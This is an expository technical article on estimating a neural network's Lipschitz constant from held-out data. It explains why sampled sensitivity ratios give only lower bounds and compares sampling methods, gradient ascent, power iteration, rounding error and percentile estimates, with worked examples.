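# Estimating the Lipschitz constant of a neural network from held-out data

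## What a Lipschitz constant is and what a finite sample can show about it

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output of a function can change when its input changes. The idea carries the name of Rudolf Lipschitz, a German mathematician of the nineteenth century. Take two different inputs, x and y, and divide the distance between their outputs by the distance between the inputs themselves. This quotient is the sensitivity ratio of the pair. The Lipschitz constant of a function f over a region is the largest sensitivity ratio in that region or, if the ratios creep up to a ceiling without reaching it, the ceiling:

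L = sup ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖, over all pairs x ≠ y in the region.

If the constant is 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3, wherever in the region the move happens.

For a neural network, the constant limits how much a small change to the input, such as noise on a camera image, can change the output. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), a review of the field, connects it to robustness, performance on new data and the course of training. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, so no known exact method stays fast as networks grow. Practitioners therefore often estimate it. They run the network on held-out data, meaning examples not used in its training, compute sensitivity ratios, and report the largest ratio or something close to it.

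### Region, norm and gradient

A Lipschitz constant is defined over a region of the input space. A global constant covers the whole space. A local constant covers a limited part of it, such as a ball around one image, and can't exceed the global constant because the smaller region contains only some of the same pairs of inputs. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) use an intermediate "effective" constant, which covers the part of the input space where the data lie and its neighbourhood. People care about this region for many purposes, though nobody can draw its border exactly.

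The Lipschitz constant also depends on how one measures distance. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, allow any norm for the inputs and any other for the outputs. A function that adds up the 784 pixel values of a 28-by-28 image has constant 1 if the input distance is the sum of the absolute pixel changes, 28 if it is Euclidean distance, and 784 if it is the largest change in any single pixel. Storing the pixels on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, while keeping the output on its original scale, divides each of these constants by 255. A published constant therefore means little without its norm and input scale. Some functions, though, have the same constant in many norms. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax, the function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, has constant 1/2 in every standard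 p-norm, a family that includes the three distances above.

The Lipschitz constant can also be found from derivatives. The Jacobian norm at a point is the largest factor by which the function stretches an infinitesimal input change there; for a function of one variable, it is the size of the slope. Over a convex region, one that contains the whole segment between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest Jacobian norm, or the supremum if no point attains it. The constant is at most this value because each small step along the segment from x to y changes the output by at most the local Jacobian norm times the step's length, so the total change is at most the largest norm on the segment times the distance from x to y. *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) uses this argument to relate the ratios of sampled pairs to gradients.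 The constant is also at least this value because, for two points close enough together along the direction of greatest stretch, the ratio of output change to input distance is as near as one likes to the local Jacobian norm.

Luo and colleagues state the equality for convex regions, and it can fail on other regions. For example, if the region consists of the intervals [0, 0.4] and [0.6, 1], and f is 0 on the first and 1 on the second, the slope is zero everywhere, but the pair 0.4 and 0.6 has a ratio of 5.

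Most networks also have kinks. A ReLU unit computes max(0, z), which has no derivative at z = 0. Jordan and Dimakis proved that the equality still holds if, at a kink, one uses the Jacobians from nearby points and all their averages. They also found that standard software can return the wrong gradient at a kink. The function 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x) is just x, with slope 1 everywhere, but the machine-learning library PyTorch returns a slope of 2 at x = 0. They also show that almost every choice of weights avoids this error.

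A small function makes all of this concrete and will serve as the running example:

f(x) = x + 9 max(0, x − 0.9), for x between 0 and 1, with inputs drawn uniformly.

Suppose a continuous function on [0, 1] has slope 1 up to 0.9 and slope 10 beyond. Because the interval is convex, the function's Lipschitz constant is its largest slope, 10, while its local constant over [0, 0.9] is only 1. A sampled pair of points gives a ratio of the change in output to the distance between the inputs. The pair 0.2 and 0.6 has a ratio of 1. The pair 0.5 and 0.95 has a ratio of 2, because the slope is 1 over most of the segment between them. Only a pair with both points at 0.9 or above, such as 0.92 and 0.97, has a ratio of 10, and a pair drawn uniformly at random has a 1% chance of falling there.

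### What the constant is for

The best-known use concerns classifiers. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest one. Its margin at an input is the gap between the score of the chosen class and the score of a rival. Suppose that the margin, as a function of the input, has Lipschitz constant L. Moving the input by a distance d then lowers the margin by at most L times d, so the rival cannot overtake before d reaches

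margin / L.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives this result in full. When there are several rival classes, it computes the radius for each and keeps the smallest. It also gives a local version, in which L is the constant over a ball of radius R around the input. The guaranteed radius is then at most R, even if the quotient is larger, because the local constant does not limit how fast the function changes outside the ball.

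The running example shows how an error in L affects the computed radius. Let f(x) be the score of one class, and let the rival class have a fixed score of 1.4. At x = 1 the first score is 1.9, so the margin is 0.5, and dividing by the true constant 10 gives a radius of 0.05. This radius is exact, because the scores tie at x = 0.95. Someone who sampled only inputs below 0.9 might estimate the constant as 1 and compute a radius of 0.5. That is ten times too large, and the decision changes well within it. Overestimating the constant would only have made the radius smaller than necessary. The direction of an error in L therefore matters as much as its size.

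### Two constants that go by one name

Some papers that estimate a Lipschitz constant "from data" estimate the constant of the trained model, using the model's own outputs or gradients. *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) does this with pairs of images from the test split of a dataset. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) does it for a model that predicts how a system's internal state evolves, comparing predictions 20 steps ahead for 240 pairs of validation states.

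Some methods need the Lipschitz constant of the unknown function behind the labels. In *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions*, Murali, Rojas and Baumann (2026) need to know how quickly the true probability of a class changes between inputs, such as two similar recorded heartbeats. Nobody can measure that probability, because the data contain only class labels. Two nearly identical heartbeats with different labels would produce an enormous ratio even if the probability hardly changed between them. Murali and colleagues therefore assume a limit on how much the probability can differ between close neighbours with the same label. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) also targets an unknown system, and subtracts a known bound on the measurement noise before computing the ratio.

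The label constant and the model constant are easy to confuse because the same formula is often used to estimate both. Murali and colleagues trace most estimators to one that Strongin published in 1973, which multiplies the largest observed ratio by a chosen factor, whether the outputs came from a network or a sensor. The two constants can still differ greatly. If the labels in the running example came from the function g(x) = x, the label constant would be 1 and the model constant 10. Training also shows the difference. Khromov and Singh trained networks with hidden layers of 256 and 65,536 units on a small digit dataset, and the largest Jacobian norm on the training inputs grew 63-fold and 40-fold from the start of training to the end, while the labels stayed the same.

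*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) estimates the Lipschitz constant of the difference between a robot's true motion and a learned model of it. This constant limits how quickly the model's error can grow as the robot moves away from states where that error has been measured.

Estimating a network's Lipschitz constant from held-out data is a problem of the first kind. It needs inputs to run the model on but no labels, and the model's outputs are exact up to rounding.

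### Why the inputs should be held out

Training adjusts a model at its training inputs, so its behaviour is least typical there. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) points out that a penalty on the Jacobian at the training examples guarantees flatness only for infinitesimal moves away from them. Its extreme example is a sharp spike, where the gradient is zero at the very tip and huge right beside it. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) proves that two smooth networks can match on every training input throughout training, with identical losses, and still change by different amounts at a held-out input. The construction adds a bump that is zero at every training input.

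The evidence on how much these possibilities matter in practice is mixed. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) examined training methods that make a network locally smooth, and found large gaps between training and test accuracy, with even larger gaps for accuracy under deliberate attack. Accuracy doesn't measure steepness, but one would expect this pattern if the smoothness held mainly around the training inputs. Khromov and Singh compared the largest Jacobian norm on the training set with the largest on a set that also included the test inputs and random mixtures of training and test inputs. The largest norm on the expanded set was much closer to the training-set value than to an upper bound computed from the weights. So for networks with ordinary training, the choice of inputs may not change the largest norm much.

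The stronger reason for holding inputs out is statistical. A model does not depend on inputs that weren't used to make it, so they can be treated as fresh draws from their source. Any probability statement about the next input requires this property, which an input permanently loses once it is used in training.

### Every observed ratio is a lower bound

The Lipschitz constant is at least as large as the ratio of output distance to input distance for every pair of points in the region, including every sampled pair. So the largest observed ratio cannot exceed the constant, and neither can the average or any percentile of the observed ratios. Regier and Stark (2013), in *Mini-Minimax Uncertainty Quantification for Emulators*, draw the same conclusion for computationally demanding simulations, where no line through two observations is steeper than the function at its steepest. The argument also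 applies to sampled Jacobian norms on an open convex region, where every sampled point is surrounded by other points in the region. The exception is at kinks, where software may return a matrix that is not a true Jacobian.

The largest ratio of output difference to input distance in a sample is a guaranteed lower bound on the Lipschitz constant only if the outputs are exact. With noisy labels, a ratio can exceed the constant of the underlying function. Multiplying the largest ratio by a factor above one, as in Strongin's formula, also removes the guarantee, because the product may be above or below the true constant.

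A lower bound can refute a claimed upper bound. If a supplier claims that a model's constant is at most 5, the single pair 0.92 and 0.97 in the running example refutes the claim, but no number of pairs with ratios below 5 would confirm it. *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020) states that lower bounds and heuristic estimates give a general sense of a network's robustness but do not certify it. A lower bound cannot certify robustness because using it for L in the margin calculation gives a radius that is too large or, at best, exactly right.

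If one step of a predictive model has Lipschitz constant L, then 20 steps together have a constant of at most L to the power 20, and *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* proves that every 20-step ratio is within this limit. But sampled 20-step ratios below 1 do not show that the one-step constant is below 1, because the sample may have missed the steep places and because later steps can shrink what an earlier step stretched.

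A sampled maximum can fall only slightly below the true Lipschitz constant. Khromov and Singh trained a classifier on points in a two-dimensional square, where a near-exhaustive search is possible. The largest Jacobian norm was 135.8 on the training points and 144.2 on a million points spread over the whole square, a difference of about 6 percent. They attribute the small gap to the decision boundary, where the function changes fastest and which runs close to the training points. The higher figure is still a lower bound, but with a million points in two dimensions, the true maximum is unlikely to be much higher. No comparable search exists for images. On the photograph collection ImageNet, they instead mixed the 1,000 images with the highest Jacobian norms and measured again, and the norms shifted upward by less than a factor of two. This is decent evidence about the neighbourhood of real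 photographs, but it shows very little about the rest of the input space.

### A steep place between the samples

A finite set of input-output pairs cannot give an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant without further assumptions about the function, because a function can match every pair and still be arbitrarily steep where there are no samples.

Take the function f(x) = x and evaluate it at 1,000 evenly spaced points, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. Every sensitivity ratio is exactly 1. Now add a tent in the gap between 0.500 and 0.501:

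t(x) = max(0, 0.05 − 100 |x − 0.5005|).

The tent t rises from zero at 0.500 to a height of 0.05 in the middle of the gap, then falls back to zero at 0.501. Each side is 0.0005 wide, so the slopes are 100 and −100. The sum f + t has a slope of 101 on the way up, which is its Lipschitz constant. At all 1,000 points, f + t has the same outputs as f, so every ratio is also the same. Any procedure applied to those outputs must therefore give the same answer for both functions, and that answer is a valid upper bound for f + t only if it is at least 101. A tent of height 5 in the same gap would raise the constant above 10,000, and one of height 0.0005 would raise it from 1 to 2.

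The argument does not depend on exotic functions. Three ReLU units produce the tent exactly:

t(x) = 100 max(0, x − 0.5) − 200 max(0, x − 0.5005) + 100 max(0, x − 0.501).

Gradients do not help either. Narrowing the tent slightly, so that it stands clear of both neighbouring samples, leaves all 1,000 sampled slopes at 1. In higher dimensions, a bump can be hidden in the same way inside any ball that contains no sample, and there is far more empty space to put it in. Regier and Stark illustrate how much with a climate model that had 21 input parameters and 1,154 runs. They assumed, optimistically, that its true constant was no larger than the largest observed ratio. Even so, the worst-case error in predicting the model's output at an untried setting was no smaller than it would have been with a single run at the centre of the parameter space.

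The tent was placed after the samples were chosen. If instead it is there first, covers a thousandth of the input space, and 1,000 inputs are then drawn uniformly at random, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37 percent. Random sampling therefore allows probability statements about how much of the input space is steep, but these do not limit how steep the missed part is. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, similarly concludes that for noisy simulations one cannot estimate an upper bound on the constant without sampling every input, but can construct a lower bound that holds with a chosen probability.

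Further assumptions can restore an upper bound. Murali and colleagues mention limits on higher derivatives as one option. In the example with 1,000 points, suppose we know that the function's slope changes by at most 100 per unit of input. Within each gap the slope must equal 1 somewhere, because the output rises by exactly the width of the gap. Across a gap of 0.001 the slope can differ from 1 by at most 0.1, so the constant between the first and last samples is at most 1.1, which rules out the tent. The difficulty is knowing the limit. Murali and colleagues suggest a motor with a maximum torque as a case where the limit follows from physics. A ReLU network has no such limit, because its slope jumps at every kink, as it does at 0.9 in the running example.

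The argument doesn't apply when the weights are available. The sampled outputs don't reveal the tent, but it appears in the formula above as three units with weights of 100, −200 and 100. Adding the absolute values of these weights to the slope of x gives 401, a valid upper bound on the true constant of 101, without evaluating the function. An upper bound proved from the weights in this way is called a certified bound. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes much tighter certified bounds for small networks that read handwritten digits, over balls around test images with radii from 1/2 down to 1/256.

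## Choosing the pairs and measuring the ratios

The first step is to choose the norms, the input scale and the output to measure, because a classifier's raw scores, probabilities and margin all have different constants. A few lines of code can then draw inputs from the held-out data, form pairs, run the model on both members of each pair, and divide the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs. Storing each ratio with its pair takes little storage and lets someone else recompute a surprising ratio in higher precision.

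Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) give the procedure as an algorithm in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. They study fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on a new task, and used the procedure to see how a model's sensitivity changes as its weights move. At each of ten distances from the original weights, they generated 100 altered models, computed the ratio for 1,000 pairs of data points on each model, and kept the largest. The largest ratio was 0.0207 at the original weights and 0.0211 at the greatest distance. A second run, with 100 pairs, started at 0.0145. The two runs alter different layers, but neither has altered anything at the original weights, so most of the gap between 0.0145 and 0.0207 probably comes from the number of pairs.

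Two details limit what these figures show. The pairs came from the training data, although the same code would work on held-out inputs. The ratios also measure the model's response to a change in its input, whereas the theorems they are meant to support concern its response to a change in its weights.

Empirical estimates differ mostly in how they choose the second point of each pair. In this table, J(x) is the Jacobian at x, ε is the size of a perturbation, and k is the number of directions or steps tried per input.

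| Second point | Quantity stored | Cost for n inputs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another held-out input | ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖ | n runs for up to n(n − 1)/2 ratios | Average steepness between data points |
| The nearest held-out input | The same, with y nearest to x | n runs and a neighbour search | Steepness at the finest scale the data offer |
| x plus a random δ of size ε | ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖δ‖ | n(k + 1) runs | Typical response to noise |
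| x plus the best δ that gradient ascent finds | The same ratio, maximised over δ of size at most ε | About nk forward and backward passes | The steepest nearby change within reach of the search |
| None (the limit of a vanishing step) | ‖J(x)‖ | n backward passes for one output, about nk forward and backward passes for many | Steepness at x itself |

### Pairs of data points

Running the model usually takes most of the compute, and n runs are enough to compute the ratios of all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. In the running example, 30 uniform inputs give 435 pairs. The probability that at least one of them has a ratio of 10 is 82 percent, since that requires only two inputs at 0.9 or above. Splitting the same 30 inputs into 15 separate pairs lowers this probability to 14 percent. However, the 435 ratios share inputs, so they are not independent, which complicates any probability statement about them.

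*Learning from Interval Targets* (2025) applies the all-pairs method to five public datasets, the largest of which has 9,568 records, or about 46 million pairs. It computes the ratios from labels rather than a model's outputs, so it estimates the Lipschitz constant of the labels. The paper reports the 95th percentile of the ratios, and the outliers were about 100 times larger. Such outliers may be noise in the labels, but if an outlier computed from a model's outputs survives a check for rounding error, the model really is that steep somewhere between the two inputs.

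The ratio for a pair of points can't exceed the average Jacobian norm along the segment between them. It is large only if the function is steep in roughly the segment's direction over much of the segment, and the output never moves back toward its starting value. Two unrelated photographs are far apart, so their ratio averages the function's rate of change over a long stretch of input space.

Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, show how much this averaging can lower the estimate. They ran a million random pairs of ImageNet photographs through the convolutional layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the largest ratio was 0.00732. They then computed the Jacobian norm at just 500 photographs and found a maximum of 1.44, about 200 times as high. Their explanation is that the direction of greatest stretch varies from one photograph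 to the next, and that the stretch is large only in a small neighbourhood of each.

Some older papers published the whole histogram of such measurements. Zou and colleagues did so for their 500 Jacobian norms, which ranged from about 0.2 to the maximum. *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* did it for sensitivity ratios in generative adversarial networks, where an image generator trains against a discriminator network that tries to tell its images from real ones. The ratios were computed from the discriminator's outputs on 2,000 pairs, each with one real and one generated image. A tighter constraint on the discriminator's weights moved the histogram towards zero and, up to a point, improved the generated images. At the tightest setting, the histogram collapsed to zero, the discriminator could no longer tell real from fake, and image quality dropped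 sharply. An untrained discriminator also had low ratios, so a low empirical estimate may mean either that a model is smooth or that it has learned nothing.

What such a statistic measures depends on how the pairs are chosen. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* defines its quantity for two states drawn independently from the validation distribution, and describes the result as "a strictly empirical notion tied to the pair distribution".

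Pairing each input with its nearest neighbour shortens the segments. When the inputs lie on a line, the steepest pair is always adjacent, or ties with an adjacent pair, because the slope over a longer interval is a weighted average of the slopes over the gaps inside it. With 1,000 inputs in the running example, about 10 percent of the neighbour pairs have a ratio of 10, compared with 1 percent of all pairs.

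In high dimensions, nearest neighbours can be only slightly closer than random pairs. Suppose the inputs are images of 784 pixels, each pixel independently uniform between 0 and 1. Two random images are then about 11.4 apart in Euclidean distance, and even the nearest of 10,000 others is only about 8 percent closer. Real images have closer neighbours because they resemble each other much more than uniform noise does, but the ratio still can't be measured at distances smaller than the smallest distance between distinct inputs in the dataset.

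### Random perturbations

To go below that floor, one can create the second point by adding a small random vector to a held-out input. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) does this with Gaussian noise. During training, it penalizes pairs of neighbouring points whose ratio exceeds a target, and it then reports the mean ratio over the pairs on which it evaluates the penalty. The paper notes that this mean is only a lower bound on the true constant. The bound is weak because a mean can be far below the maximum and the penalty has pushed down these same ratios. The mean shows how well training enforced the penalty, but it gives much less information about directions that Gaussian noise rarely takes.

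*Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) replaces the data points with a regular grid and uses a fixed perturbation of 0.005. Penalizing the networks' Lipschitz constant during training cut their largest measured sensitivity by about 56 percent and raised the test error by about 2 percent. Unlike random inputs, a grid covers the region evenly. But this grid has 2,001 points along each coordinate, so it needs about 4 million inputs in two dimensions and 8 billion in three.

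In high dimension, the bigger difficulty is the direction of the perturbation. Take a model with a single output and let g be its gradient at x. For a small step of length ε in the direction of a unit vector u,

f(x + εu) − f(x) ≈ ε (g · u),

so the sensitivity ratio is |g · u|. It reaches its maximum, the gradient norm ‖g‖, only if u points along g or directly against it. Now let u be a uniformly random direction in d dimensions. Rotating the coordinate axes does not change the distribution of u, so we may choose the first axis to lie along g. The ratio is then ‖g‖ times |u₁|, where u₁ is the first coordinate of u. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same mean, so

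E[u₁²] = 1/d.

In d dimensions, the root-mean-square slope along a random direction is about 1/√d times the gradient norm. For a 784-pixel image, this factor is 1/28, or 3.6 percent.

Trying more random directions and keeping the best helps very little. In high dimension, u₁ follows a nearly normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√d. The largest of 10,000 such values is typically about four standard deviations above zero, which for d = 784 is 4/28, or about 14 percent of the gradient norm. Reaching half of the gradient norm would take on the order of 10⁵⁰ random directions.

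For a model with several outputs, the mean square of the ratio is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, divided by d. Dividing the same sum by the square of the Jacobian norm gives s, the "stable rank" in the title of *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs*. A random direction gives a ratio of about √(s/d) times the norm, and s can't exceed the number of outputs. For a classifier with 784 inputs and ten scores, the ratio in a random direction is therefore at most about 11 percent of the Jacobian norm, and less if one direction dominates.

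Random perturbations are a poor way to look for the largest ratio, but they are the right way to test how a model responds to sensor noise.

Softmax is a good test of random sampling because its Lipschitz constant has been proved to be 1/2. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* takes vectors that trained networks feed into their softmax functions, adds random perturbations of fixed size, and records the largest ratio. Most of these vectors are attention scores, which determine how much weight a transformer gives each part of its input. With 100 prompts from PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physics, the largest ratio was 0.4999 for the language model GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3. Both exceed 1/4, which an earlier paper had incorrectly reported as an upper bound. For the final scores of ResNet-50, an image classifier, the largest ratio over 25,000 images stayed well below 1/2.

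The success with language models is consistent with the 1/√d calculation. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so near the start of a prompt the attention softmax has only two or three inputs that matter. In two or three dimensions a random direction is often close to the best one, and the experiment tried an enormous number of directions. By contrast, ResNet-50's softmax takes 1,000 scores for ImageNet, and its Jacobian is also small wherever the classifier is confident. The paper's reinforcement-learning experiment fits this explanation too. It scaled the inputs of a two-way softmax by 4, which raises the true constant to 2, and the estimate was 1.9996.

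In ten dimensions, one well-chosen pair gives a larger ratio than any of these samples. The paper takes a vector with two equal entries and eight entries lower by 20, and moves it by 0.0001 along the direction of greatest stretch, which raises one of the equal entries and lowers the other. The ratio is 0.49999995, while a random direction from the same starting point would give about 0.16. The study perturbs only the softmax's own inputs, so the results do not bound the Lipschitz constant of the network that contains it.

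### Gradient ascent on the ratio

Projected gradient ascent can also find a steep direction. It uses backpropagation, the method that computes gradients during training, to compute the gradient of the ratio with respect to δ. The search starts from a small random δ, because the ratio is undefined at δ = 0. Each step moves δ a little way along the gradient, then pulls it back if it has left the allowed ball or the range of valid inputs. The search keeps the largest ratio from any step.

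Using the gradient solves the problem of finding the right direction, which random sampling has to guess. Where a single-output model is nearly linear, changing the input by δ changes the output by about g · δ, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. The gradient of that change with respect to δ is about g for any δ. One backward pass, which takes about as much compute as two or three runs of the model, therefore gives a direction that 10,000 random tries would miss by a wide margin.

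This method can also miss steep regions, as the running example shows. At x = 0.85, with perturbations of up to 0.1, the largest ratio is 5.5, for the step to 0.95. But the ratio is 1 for every second point below 0.9, so its gradient there is zero and a search that starts at δ = 0.02 never moves. A search that starts at δ = 0.06 is already past the kink and climbs to 5.5. At x = 0.5, no starting point helps, because the slope is 1 throughout the ball. Trying several random starts per input reduces the first problem but not the second.

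If both points can move, the search could reach a ratio of 10. The points might also move away from anything that resembles the data, and the result would then apply to a larger region than the one of interest. Either version of the search gives the ratio of an actual pair, so the result is still a lower bound.

The most thorough recent measurement of this kind is in *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Flow matching generates an image by starting from noise and changing it in many small steps, with a network computing the direction and speed of each step. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, extra steps do not let a plain flow-matching model solve problems that need longer chains of reasoning. One condition is that the network's Lipschitz constant stays bounded as problems get longer, and the measurement was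 meant to check whether a trained network meets it.

Their test task was to colour five long lines that cross one another over m stages, with m from 1 to 50. For each m, they ran the model on 30 held-out problems for 50 steps each and searched around every intermediate image, which gave about 75,000 starting points. They changed the noisy image and the encoded problem statement together and measured distance as the largest change in any coordinate. They searched around each starting point at radii of 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3.

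Gradient ascent matters as much in this norm as in the Euclidean one. If each of d coordinates moves by ε with a random sign and the output is equally sensitive to all of them, their effects mostly cancel, and the typical change is again 1/√d of what the best choice of signs would give.

The largest ratio rose with m for short problems and levelled off around 400 from m = 30 onwards, with an overall maximum of 580. Zhang and colleagues say that these are not certified bounds, and they rely on the absence of continued growth, not on the values. That is a reasonable use of a lower bound, but a plateau in the estimates indicates a plateau in the true constant only if the search falls short by a similar factor at every length. If steep directions are harder to find in longer problems, the estimates could level off while the constant keeps growing. Repeating the search with many more ascent steps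 at a few values of m would check this with little compute. The theorem also requires the bound to hold for all inputs, whereas the search stays within 0.3 of images that the model produced.

### The Jacobian norm and power iteration

As the radius shrinks to zero, the largest ratio around x approaches the Jacobian norm at x, if the function is differentiable there. For a single output, such as the margin between two classes, the Euclidean Jacobian norm is the length of the gradient, so one backward pass computes it without a search.

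With m outputs, the Jacobian has m rows and takes m backward passes to compute in full. That is fine for ten class scores but not for a model that outputs an image. Power iteration finds the norm without building the matrix:

1. Choose a random unit vector v in the input space.
2. Compute u = Jv, the output change per unit step along v. Automatic differentiation does this in one forward pass.
3. Compute w = Jᵀu with one backward pass.
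4. Replace v with w divided by its length, and return to step 2.

The length of Jv converges to the Jacobian norm. Each round multiplies the part of v along each stretching direction by the square of that direction's stretch factor, so the direction with the largest factor soon dominates. If a Jacobian stretches one direction by 10 and another by 5, and v starts halfway between them, the successive estimates are 7.91, 9.78 and 9.99. If the two largest factors are nearly equal, v settles slowly, but the estimate is then close to the norm anyway. In high dimension, the random start has only about 1/√d of its length along the direction with the largest factor, which adds a few rounds. Stopping early still gives a valid lower bound, because the length of Jv for a unit vector v never exceeds the norm.

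*Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* uses the same iteration on the weight matrices of single layers and traces it to a 1929 paper. The resulting norms each describe one layer in isolation, unlike the norm of the network's Jacobian, which describes the whole network at one input. At a given photograph, each ReLU or pooling unit in AlexNet either passes a value on or blocks it, so Zou and colleagues deleted the blocked rows from the layers' matrices and calculated their norm from the product of the reduced matrices.

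An estimate from sampled Jacobian norms still depends on which inputs are sampled. In the running example, the probability that at least one of 30 uniform inputs has slope 10 is 96 percent, compared with 82 percent for at least one pair of the same inputs. Zou and colleagues also compared 50 photographs of tench with 50 images of Gaussian noise. The Jacobian norms for noise were much more tightly clustered and had a clearly smaller mean, so an estimate from noise images would have been too low for photographs. The tench photographs covered about the same range as the full set of 500, which made Zou and colleagues more confident that their maximum was nearly tight. This is weak support, since two samples from the same source can easily agree and both miss a rare steep region.

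*Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026) studies language models whose weights have been rounded to very few bits. It writes the Lipschitz constant as the largest Jacobian norm over the domain and estimates a lower bound from a small sample of inputs. According to the paper, this measure does not strictly satisfy the definition of a Lipschitz constant but is the more practical estimate.

### The size of the step

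A Jacobian norm describes a single point, while a finite step averages over a distance. In the running example, a step of 0.05 to the left from x = 0.95 gives a ratio of 10, a step of 0.1 gives 5.5, and a step of 0.5 gives 1.9, because more of the segment lies where the slope is gentle. But a finite step can reach a steep region that the derivative at the starting point does not reflect. At x = 0.85 the slope is 1, but the step to 0.95 has a ratio of 5.5.

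Features narrower than the step are the easiest to miss. The tent in the previous section gave a function with a Lipschitz constant of 101, but it is only 0.05 high. With a perturbation of 0.005, the size used in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*, no pair of points on that function has a ratio above 11, even if one point is at the peak.

The same reasoning limits the step sizes that could have produced the maximum ratio of 580 in the flow-matching study. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest output they observed was below 10. If that also holds at the perturbed inputs, two outputs differ by less than 20, and the ratio for a step of size ε is below 20/ε. That is about 67 for a step of 0.3 and 200 for a step of 0.1. A ratio of 580 would then require a step smaller than 0.035, so they could not have found it by searching only steps of 0.1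 or more.

Zou and colleagues measured the effect on AlexNet by moving a photograph different distances along its direction of greatest stretch. The ratio approached the Jacobian norm slowly as the steps shrank, and came close to it only when they were very small.

The radius may matter less when comparing models. *Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026), for example, found that image generators trained to imitate a slower model in only a few steps are more brittle than the slower model. A slight change to the input or the weights can drastically alter their next step of generation. If two models have similar structure, the loss from random directions and the averaging over distance may affect both about equally. The quotient of their average ratios could then stay fairly steady as the radius changes, even though both averages move. This quotient would still compare only average sensitivity,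 and the quotient of the two maxima could be different.

Rounding error makes the ratio unreliable for very small steps. Computers commonly store numbers with 32 bits, which leaves gaps of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ between the available values from 1 to 2. Rounding can shift each output by half of that, so the difference between two outputs can be off by 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and dividing by the step magnifies the error. For a step of 10⁻⁴, the ratio is off by at most 0.0012. For a step of 10⁻⁷, the error can be 1.2, as large as the slope over most of the running example. The error is larger in a real network because rounding errors build up from layer to layer.

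Rounding can push a ratio up as well as down, and a ratio that is too high is no longer a lower bound. For a smooth function whose slope changes by at most c per unit of input, and outputs with rounding error at most η, the error of the ratio as an estimate of the slope is at most

cε/2 + 2η/ε,

which is smallest at ε = 2√(η/c). With c = 1 and η = 6 × 10⁻⁸, the best step is about 0.0005. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, common for large models, neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart, so adding 0.003 to an input of 1 changes nothing at all.

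Backpropagation avoids dividing by a small number, so Jacobian norms have much less rounding error. For finite steps, 64-bit arithmetic reduces this error, and measuring at several radii helps detect it. If the ratio grows in proportion to 1/ε as the step size ε shrinks, the cause is probably rounding error or a jump in the output, but if it settles to a steady value, it probably reflects the model's slope.

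## Using a high percentile in place of the maximum

The largest sensitivity ratio in a sample is the obvious estimate of the Lipschitz constant, because it is the best lower bound the sample offers. Many practitioners instead report the 95th or 99th percentile of the ratios. This is usually a worse lower bound, but it stabilizes as the sample grows, and a few bad measurements barely change it.

### Why the largest ratio is unstable

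The maximum depends on one pair, and it can only rise as the sample grows. Tests of the same model with different numbers of pairs will therefore usually give different values, as probably happened in the two runs by Rahimi Afzal and colleagues.

Noise makes this much worse, because the ratio divides the noise by the distance between the inputs. For example, if the labels follow g(x) = x plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, at 1,000 inputs drawn uniformly from [0, 1], the true constant is 1. But the closest two inputs are typically about a millionth apart, and at that distance an error of 0.01 gives a ratio of 10,000. The share of pairs with a ratio above a large value t is about 0.023/t, so with 499,500 pairs the median of the largest ratio is about 16,000. Doubling the number of inputs roughly quadruples the number of pairs, which raises this median to about 65,000. The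 95th percentile of the ratios is about 1.24 at either sample size.

*Learning from Interval Targets* trains networks on labels that give only a range for each target. To estimate how smooth the underlying data are, it uses the 95th percentile instead of the maximum, which avoids outliers. Its estimates run from 3.23 for the abalone dataset to 14.18 for the power plant dataset. With outliers about 100 times larger than these estimates, the maximum would have been in the hundreds for abalone and above 1,000 for the power plant.

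The paper also compares the test errors of networks trained with different built-in caps on their Lipschitz constant. The cap with the lowest test error was always higher than the percentile estimate. This may be because some of the steepness in the discarded 5 percent of pairs is real. Another likely reason is that the cap comes from separate limits on each layer, which usually leave the whole network flatter than the cap allows. The paper suggests choosing the cap by testing on validation data, so its method does not depend on the percentile estimate being right.

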